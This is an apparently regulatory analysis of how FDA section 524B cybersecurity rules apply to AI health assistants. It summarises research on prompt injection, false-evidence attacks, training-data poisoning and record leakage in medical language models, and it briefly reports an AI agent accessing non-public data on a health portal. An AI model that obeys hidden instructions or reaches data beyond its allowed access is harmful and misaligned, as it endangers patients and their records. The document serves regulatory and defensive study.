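For years the FDA handled device security through its general quality rules and non-binding guidance. During that time, the WannaCry ransomware attack disrupted hospital systems and medical devices around the world. On December 29, 2022, Congress added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, and the section took effect 90 days later.

Section 524B applies to a "cyber device", which U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* defines in three parts. A cyber device:

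1. includes software that the company has validated, installed or authorised, either as the device itself or as part of it;
2. can connect to the internet; and
3. has technological characteristics, also validated, installed or authorised by the company, that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats.

The FDA interprets the second part broadly. Its *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) counts Bluetooth and even a USB port used only for servicing. An app that sends patients' questions to a model on a remote server would clearly qualify, and the Congressional Research Service expects many AI-enabled devices to qualify as well.

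A company that asks the FDA to authorise a cyber device, whether through a 510(k), a De Novo request or a premarket approval, has three main duties:

- It must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities once the device is on sale. The plan has to cover coordinated disclosure, which means procedures for handling flaws that outsiders report and for telling the people affected.
- It must have processes that give "reasonable assurance" that the device and related systems are "cybersecure", and it must supply patches. Known vulnerabilities that are unacceptable but not urgent can wait for a regular update. Critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks need a patch as soon as possible.
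- It must provide a software bill of materials, a list of the software components in the device, including commercial and open-source ones.

Congress also allowed the Secretary of Health and Human Services to add requirements by regulation and to exempt whole types of device.

The FDA can enforce these duties before a device is sold. According to the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, the agency puts an electronic 510(k) on hold if its cybersecurity section lacks accurate answers or the relevant attachments. The agency can also reject a device for weak security. Its 2026 guidance gives the example of alarm software for a nursing station that lacks the encryption needed to protect against a newly discovered threat. If the maker couldn't supply adequate test data, the FDA would probably find the software not equivalent to its predicate, and the 510(k)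 would fail. After the sale, a company that neglects its security processes or patches commits a prohibited act under the same law.

### What the FDA only recommends

Section 524B is short, and most of the security detail is in the FDA's guidance. The current version dates from February 3, 2026, the day after a new quality management rule for device makers took effect. The guidance is not binding, so a company may use another approach that satisfies the law.

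| Subject | Required by section 524B | Recommended in the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found after sale | A plan to monitor, identify and address them | Named staff, regular testing, a timetable for patches |
| Security of the device and related systems | Processes that give reasonable assurance, and patches | A threat model, a risk assessment, architecture views and test reports |
| Components | A software bill of materials | Each component's level of support, end-of-support date and known vulnerabilities |
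| Attacks by testers | Nothing specific | Penetration testing, with a report on its scope, duration, methods and findings |
| Independence of testers | Nothing specific | A statement of who did the testing and how independent they were; outside testers in some cases |

A threat model is a systematic account of who might attack a system, how they could get in, and what would stop them. Architecture views are diagrams with explanations, showing how a system's parts connect. The FDA recommends at least four kinds of view, covering the whole system, the route by which updates reach the device, particular uses that an attacker could disrupt, and harm to many patients at once. Its example of the last is a ward's bedside monitors all restarting together, with too few staff to watch every patient.

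A company can use its own staff for the testing if they are sufficiently independent of the developers, although the FDA warns that some cases may need a third party. If a third party does the testing, the company should submit that party's original report and explain any finding it has decided not to fix.

The guidance is voluntary, but ignoring it would be risky because Section 524B lets the FDA decide what information it needs, and a reviewer who finds no penetration test can ask for one. The FDA's review counts as security vetting because someone other than the maker checks the evidence before release. But the guidance describes a review of documents, so the review's value depends heavily on how hard the maker's testers tried to break the product.

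### A security file for a treatment-advice app

In case 5, a start-up sells a treatment-advice app built on a rented model. Suppose the app advises people with high blood pressure. Patients upload clinic letters and readings from a home monitor. The app looks up guidelines on the web, suggests changes to treatment, and can email a summary to the patient's doctor. The model runs on a large developer's servers. The start-up files a De Novo request, which must include evidence of the app's security.

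The threat model suits this product. The FDA advises makers to assume, for example, that an attacker controls the hospital's network. The start-up could similarly assume that an attacker may have written any letter or web page the app reads. That would give it good reason to limit what the app can do, perhaps by letting it email only a doctor the patient has registered. Innolitics gave similar advice in December 2024, telling device makers to constrain inputs and outputs so that a user couldn't turn a cleared device into ChatGPT.

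The risk assessment is harder. The FDA thinks past incidents can't show how likely an attack is, so it recommends judging how easily someone could exploit each weakness. A bug that a nurse triggers by accident once a year may be tolerable, but an attacker who discovers it can trigger it repeatedly. The same reasoning applies to a model that only occasionally obeys a hidden instruction. But the start-up must also say how much remaining risk it will accept, and the guidance gives no benchmark for a language model.

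#### The bill of materials

A bill of materials is very useful for ordinary software. If researchers find a flaw in one version of an encryption library, a hospital can search its lists for every device that contains that version. The start-up can list its own code and the libraries in its app, but for the model it can enter little more than the developer's name, the model's name and a version number.

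This entry doesn't show what data the developer trained the model on, or whether anyone tampered with it. It also says nothing about the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to a given text. The start-up has neither the weights nor the training data, and even the developer, which has both, can't find a model's weaknesses by inspecting a list of parts.

The entry still has some value because, if the developer announced a serious problem with one version, the FDA could identify the devices built on it. The FDA also wants makers to report each component's known vulnerabilities, including any in the federal cybersecurity agency's catalogue of flaws that attackers are already exploiting. This reporting works well for faults in identifiable pieces of code. A model's tendency to obey a cleverly worded letter is less likely to be listed, so the start-up could truthfully report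 no catalogued vulnerabilities in a model that is easy to manipulate.

The FDA also recommends that makers keep control of source code, for instance by having suppliers deposit a copy with a third party. A large AI developer is unlikely to deposit its model for one blood pressure app. The agency accepts that some suppliers will refuse, and asks for a plan to update or replace the component if support ends. But replacing the model could change the app considerably. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) points out that a rented model may affect what a device refuses to do and how it presents its output, while the device's maker has limited access to information about the model.

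A confidential master file from the model's developer could give the FDA some of the information the start-up can't. The agency raised the idea of a special version for foundation models in August 2026, but Innolitics reports that in 2024 FDA staff had already suggested using the existing programme for a rented model. The start-up may therefore not have to wait for a new scheme, but it would need the developer's cooperation.

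#### The architecture views

The view of harm to many patients suits a language model better than most of the file does, because every copy of the app uses the same model and searches the same web. If an attacker hid an instruction in a popular page about blood pressure drugs, the app might give the same dangerous advice to every patient whose question led it to that page. The start-up would have to explain how it would prevent this, or at least detect it quickly.

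The more detailed diagrams are harder to draw. The FDA recommends stating whether each connection between two parts of the system carries data, code or commands. In most devices these are easy to distinguish. For example, a blood pressure reading is data, and an instruction to inflate the cuff is a command. A clinic letter is meant as data, but the model may treat a sentence in it as a command. If the start-up labelled that connection "data", the label would be wrong during a prompt injection.

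Many standard controls don't help with this problem. Encryption can protect a letter in transit, and a digital signature can show that it came from the clinic unaltered, but neither shows that the contents are harmless. The FDA warns more generally that such methods "do not verify data validity". It recommends checking that incoming data has the expected format and falls within safe limits. Those checks would catch a blood pressure reading of 900, but not a malicious instruction written in grammatical English.

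#### The tests

The start-up can run many of the recommended tests on its own code. It can scan for known vulnerabilities, look for passwords left in the software, and try fuzz testing, which feeds a program malformed input to see whether it breaks. These tests are worth doing because an attacker may find it easier to steal a password than to manipulate the model. But they mostly don't apply to a model that the start-up reaches only over the internet, and fuzz testing may miss prompt injections because they can be well-formed input.

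Penetration testing is the most relevant part of the file. A skilled tester could plant instructions in letters and web pages, then see whether the app changed its advice or sent records to the wrong person. The report to the FDA would include the length of the test and the methods used. However, the guidance doesn't mention prompt injection, set a minimum number of attempts, or say how many successful attacks would be too many. A start-up could commission a conventional test of its logins and servers and submit a respectable report that barely covered the model, and whether the FDA noticed would depend on the reviewer.

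A small start-up would probably hire an outside firm, since everyone on its staff may have helped build the app. The firm could attack the app as a whole, but would need the developer's permission to attack the developer's servers. Even a thorough test would therefore leave much of the underlying system unexamined.

#### Patches and warnings

Section 524B makes the start-up responsible for patches, but the start-up can't alter the model. It can still filter the model's inputs, disable web searches or email, or switch to another model. If a flaw is serious, it can take these steps quickly while it waits for the developer to act. They may reduce the danger but probably won't eliminate it. The FDA accepts that no device can be completely secure and allows makers to use other controls when they can't fully fix a vulnerability.

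The FDA also suggests regular security tests after release, for example once a year. That may be enough for a bedside monitor, but the start-up's model could change several times between tests.

Makers can sometimes pass a risk to users by warning them about it. The FDA wants makers to do this only if users can manage the risk, and it specifically asks them to consider whether patients can. A hospital's security team can use a list of network connections to set up a firewall, but a patient can't be expected to find white text on a white background in a clinic letter, so a warning about prompt injection would do little.

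### Theft of medical records

The FDA looks mainly for attacks that could injure patients. In its 2026 guidance, it generally does not treat the loss of confidential health information as directly affecting a device's safety or effectiveness. The guidance does not cover the protection of that information under HIPAA, though the FDA reminds companies that other laws may apply.

This division of labour is reasonable for a hospital's infusion pump, because the HIPAA Security Rule requires the hospital to protect the data. It works less well for the blood pressure app, because HIPAA may not apply to a start-up that sells directly to patients. An attack that copied ten years of records without changing the app's advice could then fall outside both HIPAA and the main focus of the FDA's review.

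The FDA's review does partly cover confidentiality, which is one of the agency's five security objectives for devices. The agency expects makers to protect any data whose disclosure could harm a patient, such as a password that lets someone change a dose. Many of the controls that protect a password also protect medical records. Section 524B requires assurance that a device is "cybersecure" and doesn't limit that term to physical harm. The FDA could probably use the section to ask more about stolen records, although companies might argue that Congress meant it to support the agency's usual work on safety and effectiveness.

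### The AI threats in the 2025 draft

The FDA addressed attacks on AI more directly in draft guidance in January 2025. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) lists several ways in which an attacker could exploit a model:

- Data poisoning means putting false or altered data into a model's training material. An attacker might mislabel images of cancer so that the model learns to miss it.
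- Evasion means changing an input to deceive a finished model. For example, alterations too slight for a doctor to notice could make software classify a melanoma as a harmless mole.
- Model theft means copying a model by studying how it responds to carefully chosen inputs. The FDA groups this with model inversion, in which the attacker works out details of the model or its data.
- Data leakage means gaining access to sensitive information used to train the model or entered into it later.

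The FDA also lists overfitting, bias and performance drift. These faults are usually accidental, but the agency is concerned that an attacker could cause or worsen them.

The list omits prompt injection. The nearest equivalent is evasion, which the FDA describes as causing "incorrect classifications". That description fits software that classifies skin moles better than an assistant that emails a patient's records to a stranger. The omission is understandable because the agency based the draft on its experience of reviewing AI devices and, by the government's count, had not authorised any that used generative AI.

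The FDA would expect makers to explain how their security tests, including at least fuzz testing and penetration testing, address their model's risks. It also suggests defences, but many are available only to whoever trains the model. Adversarial training, for instance, exposes a model to deceptive inputs so that it learns to resist them, though this sometimes makes it less accurate. The blood pressure start-up could check inputs and limit access, but it couldn't retrain the developer's model or inspect its training data for poisoning. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted that the draft did not directly address the use of third-party or open-source foundation models.

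The draft still appears to be unfinished in December 2026. According to RAPS's *Industry groups call for changes to FDA's guidance*, the draft received 46 comments, and two trade associations for device makers, AdvaMed and MDMA, asked for a comprehensive revision. MDMA wanted the FDA to publish a second draft and take comments again. The FDA put the final version on its lower-priority "B-list" for the 2026 fiscal year, which ended in September.

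The draft won't represent the FDA's official view until the agency finalises it, and even then it won't be binding. For a company preparing a file today, the binding security duties come from a law that doesn't mention AI. The FDA expresses concern about prompt injection only in the August 2026 discussion paper, which has no regulatory force.

### Products that never reach the FDA

The duties in section 524B apply to "a person who submits" one of the listed applications for a cyber device. A company that submits none of these applications has no duties under the section, no matter how many people use its product or how easily an attacker could manipulate it.

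If OpenAI never asks the FDA to authorise Health in ChatGPT, section 524B won't require it to submit a security plan or a bill of materials, even if the product meets the legal definition of a device. The FDA could demand an application, and the security duties would then follow. But the agency has wide freedom not to act, and under its enforcement discretion policy it tells some companies in advance that they needn't apply.

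The January 2026 changes to that policy therefore affected security as well as medical review. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says clinical documentation tools may now benefit if a health care provider checks their recommendations and the tools don't analyse the underlying medical image. A clinician may well notice a strange recommendation, but can't tell from the screen whether the tool is leaking records.

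Section 524B also doesn't cover some products that are plainly devices. If the FDA exempts a type of device from the 510(k) process, its makers don't file a submission, so the section doesn't apply to them. The FDA still recommends that they follow its security guidance. According to the FDA, the section also doesn't apply to devices authorised before March 29, 2023, unless their makers change them in a way that requires a new submission.

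The developer of a rented model is in a similar position. When the blood pressure start-up files its De Novo request, only the start-up takes on the statutory duties. It can try to get documents and promises of quick fixes from the developer through its contract. A large hospital supplier might have the bargaining power to get them, but a small company paying the standard rate probably wouldn't.

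### How far "related systems" reach

Once a company files, Section 524B requires assurance that "the device and related systems are cybersecure". Congress didn't define "related systems", but the FDA interprets the term to include update servers, connections to hospital networks, and software that performs a product's "other functions", including nonmedical ones.

This could matter a great deal for a general-purpose assistant. Suppose OpenAI asked the FDA to authorise only ChatGPT's interpretation of symptoms. If an attacker could affect the medical advice through a medication list in ChatGPT's memory or hidden instructions from a connected email account, OpenAI would also have to show the FDA how it protects the memory and email features. The FDA's guidance warns of such an attack, in which someone hacks a non-device function to make it perform a device function.

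The FDA intends to examine related systems only as far as it needs to decide whether the device remains secure when it interacts with them. The review would probably exclude an image generator with no access to the health conversation, but it would include memory, web browsing and plugins that can affect the conversation or use its contents. Now that ChatGPT can use connected medical records in any chat, it is harder to tell which features are unrelated to health.

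The rule gives companies a reason to separate medical functions from everything else, as OpenAI partly did with its original health area, because a smaller connected system is easier to document and defend. It may also discourage companies from filing, since an application for one medical function could lead the FDA to ask about much of the company's main product.

The phrase "related systems" gives the FDA less reach into OpenAI's technology when the start-up applies with a model rented from OpenAI than when OpenAI applies for ChatGPT itself. It covers the start-up's own servers and web searches, and the FDA could ask about the connection to the rented model. But the start-up would have to provide the answers, and OpenAI would still have no duty to fix or disclose anything.

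### Changing the model after clearance

When a company needs a new submission for a change to a cyber device, the FDA asks for more security evidence if the change is likely to affect security, such as new encryption or a new way to connect. The changes it lists as unlikely to affect security include new materials, new sterilisation methods, and algorithm changes that don't alter the "architecture/software structure/connectivity".

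This is sensible for most older software. If a company updates the formula its device uses to estimate blood pressure from a pulse signal, the login screen and encryption stay the same. The new formula might be less accurate, which the FDA can examine separately, but it doesn't make the device easier to break into.

With a language model, the algorithm is part of the defence, because the app relies on the model to recognise that a sentence in a clinic letter is not an instruction from the patient. If the start-up replaces its model with a newer one from the same developer, the system diagram stays the same, and the app sends the same kind of messages to the same address. The diagram doesn't show whether the new model resists attacks much better or is more willing to follow instructions of every kind, including hidden ones.

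The FDA doesn't have to treat such a change as harmless. It describes its list as general, and a reviewer could decide that a new model changes the software's structure. The agency also reserves the right to consider known security concerns for any change. But a company that followed the list literally could submit a much shorter security file, which would refer to its earlier vulnerability plan, provide an updated bill of materials, and tell the FDA about any critical vulnerabilities and whether it had fixed any since the last authorisation. The file could be accurate even if the company had never tested the new model for prompt injection.

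Even this shorter file is required only if the change needs a submission. The FDA may have approved the change in advance under a predetermined change control plan, or the start-up may decide the change is too small to report. If the developer updates the model without notice, the start-up may file nothing.

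## How well health assistants resist attack in tests

Researchers have repeatedly made AI models give dangerous medical advice by tampering with what the models read, so a security test before release could find real weaknesses. Most experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested whether attacks could corrupt a model's advice. There is less evidence on poisoned training data and leaked records. Nearly all the experiments used bare models rather than finished products such as Health in ChatGPT.

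### Corrupted medical advice

One of the most alarming results comes from *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, December 2025). The researchers wrote 12 consultations in which a simulated patient described a problem and asked for treatment. They ran each one three times on three small commercial models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku), with and without an injected instruction. An attack counted as successful if the model recommended an unsafe or unsuitable treatment at the main decision point.

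The attacks succeeded in 102 of 108 conversations, or 94%. Without an attack, the models gave bad advice in only 4 of 108. Some attacks promoted red ginseng for diabetes. Others were designed to make the models recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman with nausea. Claude 3 Haiku refused to recommend thalidomide all three times, but the other two models complied every time. In 75 of the 108 attacked conversations, the models kept giving the bad advice even after the patient asked about safety.

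Because these were cheap, older models, the team also tried the thalidomide scenario on three flagship models in October 2025. The attack worked in all five attempts on GPT-5, all five on Gemini 2.5 Pro and four of five on Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Five attempts per model are too few to estimate success rates precisely, but they show that all three were vulnerable.

The attacker in the flagship test had unusual control, though. The researchers assumed that malicious code, for instance in a browser extension, changed the patient's message before it reached the model. Such an attacker could probably also rewrite the answer on the patient's screen, and no improvement to the model would prevent that. The experiment therefore supports the claim that fabricated medical evidence can sway a model more strongly than the claim that a stranger could easily attack a patient this way.

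Instructions hidden in documents are a more realistic threat to an assistant that reads letters and web pages. *MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) compared such attacks with instructions in the user's own message, using 13 models whose weights anyone can download, and graded how much harm each answer could do. With Qwen2.5-72B, one of the larger models, 66% of the attacks in the user's message produced answers that could cause severe harm, compared with only 8% of those hidden in documents. Just over half of the hidden attacks still produced answers that could cause at least moderate harm. A regulator setting a pass mark would therefore have to decide how harmful an answer must be to count as a failure.

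The defences in this experiment worked unevenly. Telling Qwen2.5-72B to prioritise its original instructions over anything in a retrieved document cut the rate of severe harm from hidden attacks from 7.8% to 1.6%. The same defence raised the rate slightly for a small Llama model, from 20.3% to 21.9%. The absolute rates are uncertain because another AI model graded the answers, and the researchers counted unreadable grades, about 27% of the total, as harmful. The models were also older than those in today's main health assistants.

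*MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using false information rather than malicious instructions. Each of 10,932 multiple-choice medical questions had one plausible but untrue sentence added to it. Across 11 model configurations, average accuracy fell from 71% to 38%. The models abandoned about half of the answers they had originally got right.

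The most knowledgeable model was easier to mislead than one that scored slightly lower. On unaltered questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro (high reasoning setting) scored 83.5% and GPT-5.4 (medium) scored 81.3%. The false sentences overturned 65% of Gemini's correct answers and 36% of GPT-5.4's. A company could therefore improve its model's medical exam scores without making it harder to manipulate.

False claims attributed to an authority, such as a guideline or a discharge note, were especially effective and overturned nearly 70% of correct answers. But when the researchers also supplied a true statement supporting the right answer, the overall failure rate fell to 19%, and the stronger commercial models failed less than 10% of the time. An assistant that consults several reliable sources may therefore be harder to mislead than one that reads a single forged document.

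Some of these failures may have been reasonable, since a doctor shown a convincing forged guideline might also change her mind. Clinicians who reviewed a sample of the questions judged that the original answer clearly remained correct in 84% of cases, but not in the other 16%.

Attacks also work on models that interpret images. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, injected text reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 80% to 45%. The older Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 74% to 26%. The newer model was more resistant but still far from reliable.

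Human review won't necessarily catch a successful attack. *What the model knows but does not say* (Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues, 2026) used hidden instructions to make a model leave diseases out of its answers, and physicians who read the answers flagged almost none of them. This is a problem for case 3, in which a clinician checks each note a model drafts. A clinician who knows the patient might notice a missing cancer, but one who relies on the summary has little reason to look for it.

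### The developers' figures

The large developers publish security results in system cards, documents that describe how they tested a model. Their newer models do much better in these tests, but most of the tests cover agents that browse, write code or operate software rather than give medical advice. VentureBeat reported the figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and The Decoder later reported those for Opus 5. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports OpenAI's August figures for GPT-5.6 Sol.

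| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | None in 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating software through its screen | 17.8% on one attempt; 78.6% by the 200th, or 57.1% with extra safeguards |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Instructions in the user's message | About 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Instructions in emails, web pages, files and similar material | 3.77% |
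| Claude Opus 5 | Web browsing | None in 129 scenarios |
| Claude Opus 5 | Benchmark by Gray Swan, a security company | 2.0% after 15 attempts |

The 3.77% figure is the more relevant one for a health assistant that reads letters and emails, and it means that about one hidden attack in 27 worked. TechRepublic points out that this is the rate in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a real breach.

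These results are compatible with the medical experiments because the two largely measure different things. An agent can ignore a command hidden in a web page and still rely on a false drug guideline on the same page. The guideline contains no instructions to the agent, so a defence that looks for instructions may miss it. A security test for health assistants would need to cover both hidden commands and false medical information.

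The developers also choose which tests to run and publish. Gray Swan's benchmark is closer to independent vetting because an outside company designed it, but it doesn't test a complete health product connected to a patient's records.

### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning, one of the AI threats in the FDA's 2025 draft guidance, corrupts a model before anyone uses it. In a Nature Medicine study from January 2025, Alber and colleagues added misinformation equal to 0.001% of the training data. According to a summary in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful responses rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks didn't change. A reviewer who checked only those scores would have missed the poisoning.

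Alber's team also built a filter that compares a model's claims with a structured database of biomedical facts. It caught about 92% of the harmful responses, but roughly one in five of its warnings was a false alarm. A filter like this might help a start-up that rents its model, because it checks the model's answers and doesn't require access to the training data.

In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han and colleagues (2024) planted false facts in a trained model by altering 1.1% of its weights. They tested the method on 1,025 false biomedical facts, and the model still performed well on other medical tasks.

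Both experiments required control of the training data or the weights, which outsiders don't have for ChatGPT or Claude. No comparable public test seems to exist for the current models behind the main health assistants. For products that read documents or act as agents, *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* describes prompt injection as often the more pressing risk. This is probably right, since anyone who can add text to what the assistant reads can attempt it.

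### Leaked patient data

Most experiments on leakage study accidental disclosure by models, not attacks. For example, a note-drafting model might copy a patient's mention of her brother's HIV diagnosis into her medical record. In *Evaluating privacy leakages in LLM-driven ambient clinical documentation*, researchers added private details about third parties to transcripts of consultations, and every model they tested included some of those details in its notes. An instruction to protect privacy reduced the leaks but didn't eliminate them.

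*Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* describes another test, with 81 requests that a model could satisfy only by breaching HIPAA or the European Union's data protection law. All the models failed often. Here too, a model graded the responses, and it detected leaks with 93% accuracy.

A model can also memorise and reproduce text from its training data. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models*, a review, explains that models memorise rare and unique passages at much higher rates than common ones. If a developer trains a model on patient records, a patient with an unusual disease is therefore more exposed than one with high blood pressure.

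None of these experiments tests the attack that probably worries users most, in which a hidden instruction makes an assistant send a patient's connected records to a stranger. The closest evidence is the developers' figures for agents. An outside laboratory could test the attack directly by connecting made-up records to a real product, and a regulator would learn more from this than from another set of exam questions.

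### Triage advice from ChatGPT Health

Independent researchers have tested ChatGPT Health itself, but for safety rather than security. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave the January version 60 written cases, each in 16 variants, and compared its 960 answers with the urgency level three physicians had assigned to each case.

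ChatGPT Health gave 64 answers about two clear emergencies, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). In 33 of those answers, 28 of them about asthma, it told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. It missed no emergencies in another 128 answers, which covered stroke, meningitis and two other textbook emergencies. The results show a serious weakness, but they don't show that ChatGPT Health misses half of all emergencies.

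In borderline cases, the advice changed in 13% of answers when a friend or relative in the story played down the symptoms, compared with 3% otherwise. An attacker could exploit this tendency, although the test involved no attack. The product also showed its suicide helpline banner in only 4 of 14 further cases about suicidal thoughts. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that consumer health AI may need evaluation before sale, much as medical devices do.

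OpenAI has since changed the product, and a later test of general models gave better results on different cases. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 understated the urgency of respiratory problems in 4.7% of 150 answers, compared with 9.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 13.3% for Grok 4.1. Among high-risk cases, the rates were 8%, 16% and 22%.

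These errors don't necessarily lead to injuries. The systematic review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* found no study that reported a serious adverse event attributable to AI triage. The review covers several kinds of triage tool, so it gives only limited reassurance about chatbots.

### Real incidents

Apparently no one has publicly documented a case of an attacker manipulating a health assistant to injure a patient or steal records. This is somewhat reassuring, but the products are new, and OpenAI only began letting users nationwide connect their records in July 2026. Corrupted advice would also be hard to recognise, because a patient would probably assume the chatbot had made an ordinary mistake.

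In the nearest incident, an AI agent was the intruder. *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (Health Tech World, 2026) reports that, according to officials, an OpenAI agent working on a health research task accessed non-public data on Australia's Medicare portal in June 2026. The incident shows that an agent can access health data it shouldn't, even when its assigned task is legitimate.

People also expose data when there is no attacker. *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data to unapproved AI* (Diaz, 2026) describes one such case. Vetting might have shown whether that tool was secure, but it wouldn't have stopped the employee from using one that the hospital hadn't approved. Hospitals face a similar problem with unauthorised AI agents, which *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes as a new kind of threat to personal information.

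### What a clean test result can show

Suppose an outside laboratory hides instructions in 300 clinic letters and the assistant follows none of them. If the true success rate of such attacks were 1%, the chance that all 300 would fail is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the laboratory can therefore rule out success rates above roughly 1%, but not lower ones.

The rule of three is a statistical shortcut for this calculation. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the highest plausible success rate is about 3/*n*. A 1% success rate would mean 10,000 successes in a million attempts.

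| True success rate | Successes expected in a million attempts | Chance that 300 test attempts all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | Practically zero |
| 1% | 10,000 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 74% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 97% |

The same arithmetic applies to the developers' results. No attack succeeded in the 129 browsing scenarios for Opus 5, but if each scenario counts as one independent attempt, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%. To lower that limit to 0.01%, a laboratory would need about 30,000 attempts without a success. Automated attackers make that many attempts feasible, and OpenAI already uses a model called GPT-Red to generate attacks.

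Running more attempts helps less if they resemble one another. A laboratory that tries ten kinds of attack 30 times each has made 300 attempts, but if attacks of the same kind tend to succeed or fail together, its results are closer to ten independent ones. Ten independent attempts with no successful attack would still be consistent with a true success rate as high as 26%.

The rule also assumes that future attacks will resemble those in the test. Real attackers look for whatever the test missed, and they learn from their failures. Persistence can also help them a lot. For Opus 4.6, the success rate rose from 17.8% on one attempt to 78.6% by the 200th. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have passed 78% by the eighth. Some targets were evidently much easier than others, so neither the single-attempt rate nor the average describes the risk to a particular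 patient very well.

The same model resisted all 200 attempts in the coding environment, so a test has to use the assistant with the features patients will have, including web browsing, memory and email.

An update can also make a model less resistant to attack. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2-instant did worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.1-instant, on a test of jailbreaks, in which users try to get around a model's rules. Faulty grading explained some of the difference, but some appeared to be a real decline. Anyone relying on the older model's result would have overestimated the new model's resistance. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI warns that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The warning concerns tests of whether the model behaves as intended, but it applies at least as well to security, where attackers actively look for failures.

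Testing is still informative, because serious weaknesses show up quickly. If an attack works 94% of the time, as in the 2025 experiment by Lee, Jun and colleagues, the chance that five attempts all fail is less than one in a million, so even a modest test before release would have found the problem. Testers can also compare products or versions by running the same attacks on each. On Gray Swan's benchmark, for example, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5.

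Some protections work even when the model fails to resist an attack. For example, a limit on whom the blood pressure app can email would still hold if the model followed a hidden instruction. A reviewer can inspect and test that limit much as they would in ordinary software. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder, so a reviewer should also ask how much damage a successful attack could do.

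## Federal review of general-purpose models before release

If a model tends to follow instructions hidden in a clinic letter, every product built on it may have the same weakness. One remedy is to test the model before its developer releases it, however people later use it. HIPAA's coverage depends on who holds the data, and device law's depends on what the maker intends, but this review would apply regardless of either. If all six cases ran on the same model, one review could cover them all, including the ordinary chatbot asked about chest pain.

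In the summer of 2026, the federal government set up a programme to review models before release. Participation is voluntary, and the executive order behind the programme focuses on how well a model can hack other systems rather than how well it resists manipulation.

### Executive Order 14409

The order grew out of concern about Mythos, a model Anthropic considered too dangerous to release to the public. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, reports that Mythos partly inspired an earlier draft, which President Trump backed away from shortly before signing this order on June 2. The draft asked developers to submit models 90 days ahead, and the final order cut that to 30 days, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Google, Microsoft and xAI had already agreed in May to let a Commerce Department centre evaluate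 their new models for cybersecurity, misuse and national security risks, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

Under the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), several agencies develop a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then consults other officials and decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is working on qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", organisations that get it early to help secure critical infrastructure. The public release may come later.

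The benchmark presumably tests skills such as finding a flaw in a hospital's software and writing code to exploit it. Hospitals have good reason to want models checked for these skills, but they are a poor guide to whether a model will obey an instruction hidden in a referral letter. The small models that Lee, Jun and colleagues easily manipulated would almost certainly fall below any threshold for advanced hacking, so this programme would never examine them.

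The order also gives nobody the power to stop a release. Section 3(c) bars officials from using it to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". If testers found something alarming on day 29, they could warn the developer, who could still release the model. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) fairly describes the order's purpose as giving the government an "early look" at powerful models.

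The government can also restrict models through export controls. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain an export licence before giving any foreign person, including its own employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The directive suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 until the department ended it on June 30, as Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026) records. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that section 3(c) does not address export controls, and that a covered frontier model would be a strong candidate for them. But export controls are meant to keep technology from foreign users, so they would be poorly suited to dealing with a chatbot that leaks American patients' records.

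### The unpublished framework

The agencies had 60 days to work out the details. On August 3 a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but did not describe it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House previewed it for selected companies the next day, and most of what is publicly known about its contents comes from unnamed people familiar with those discussions.

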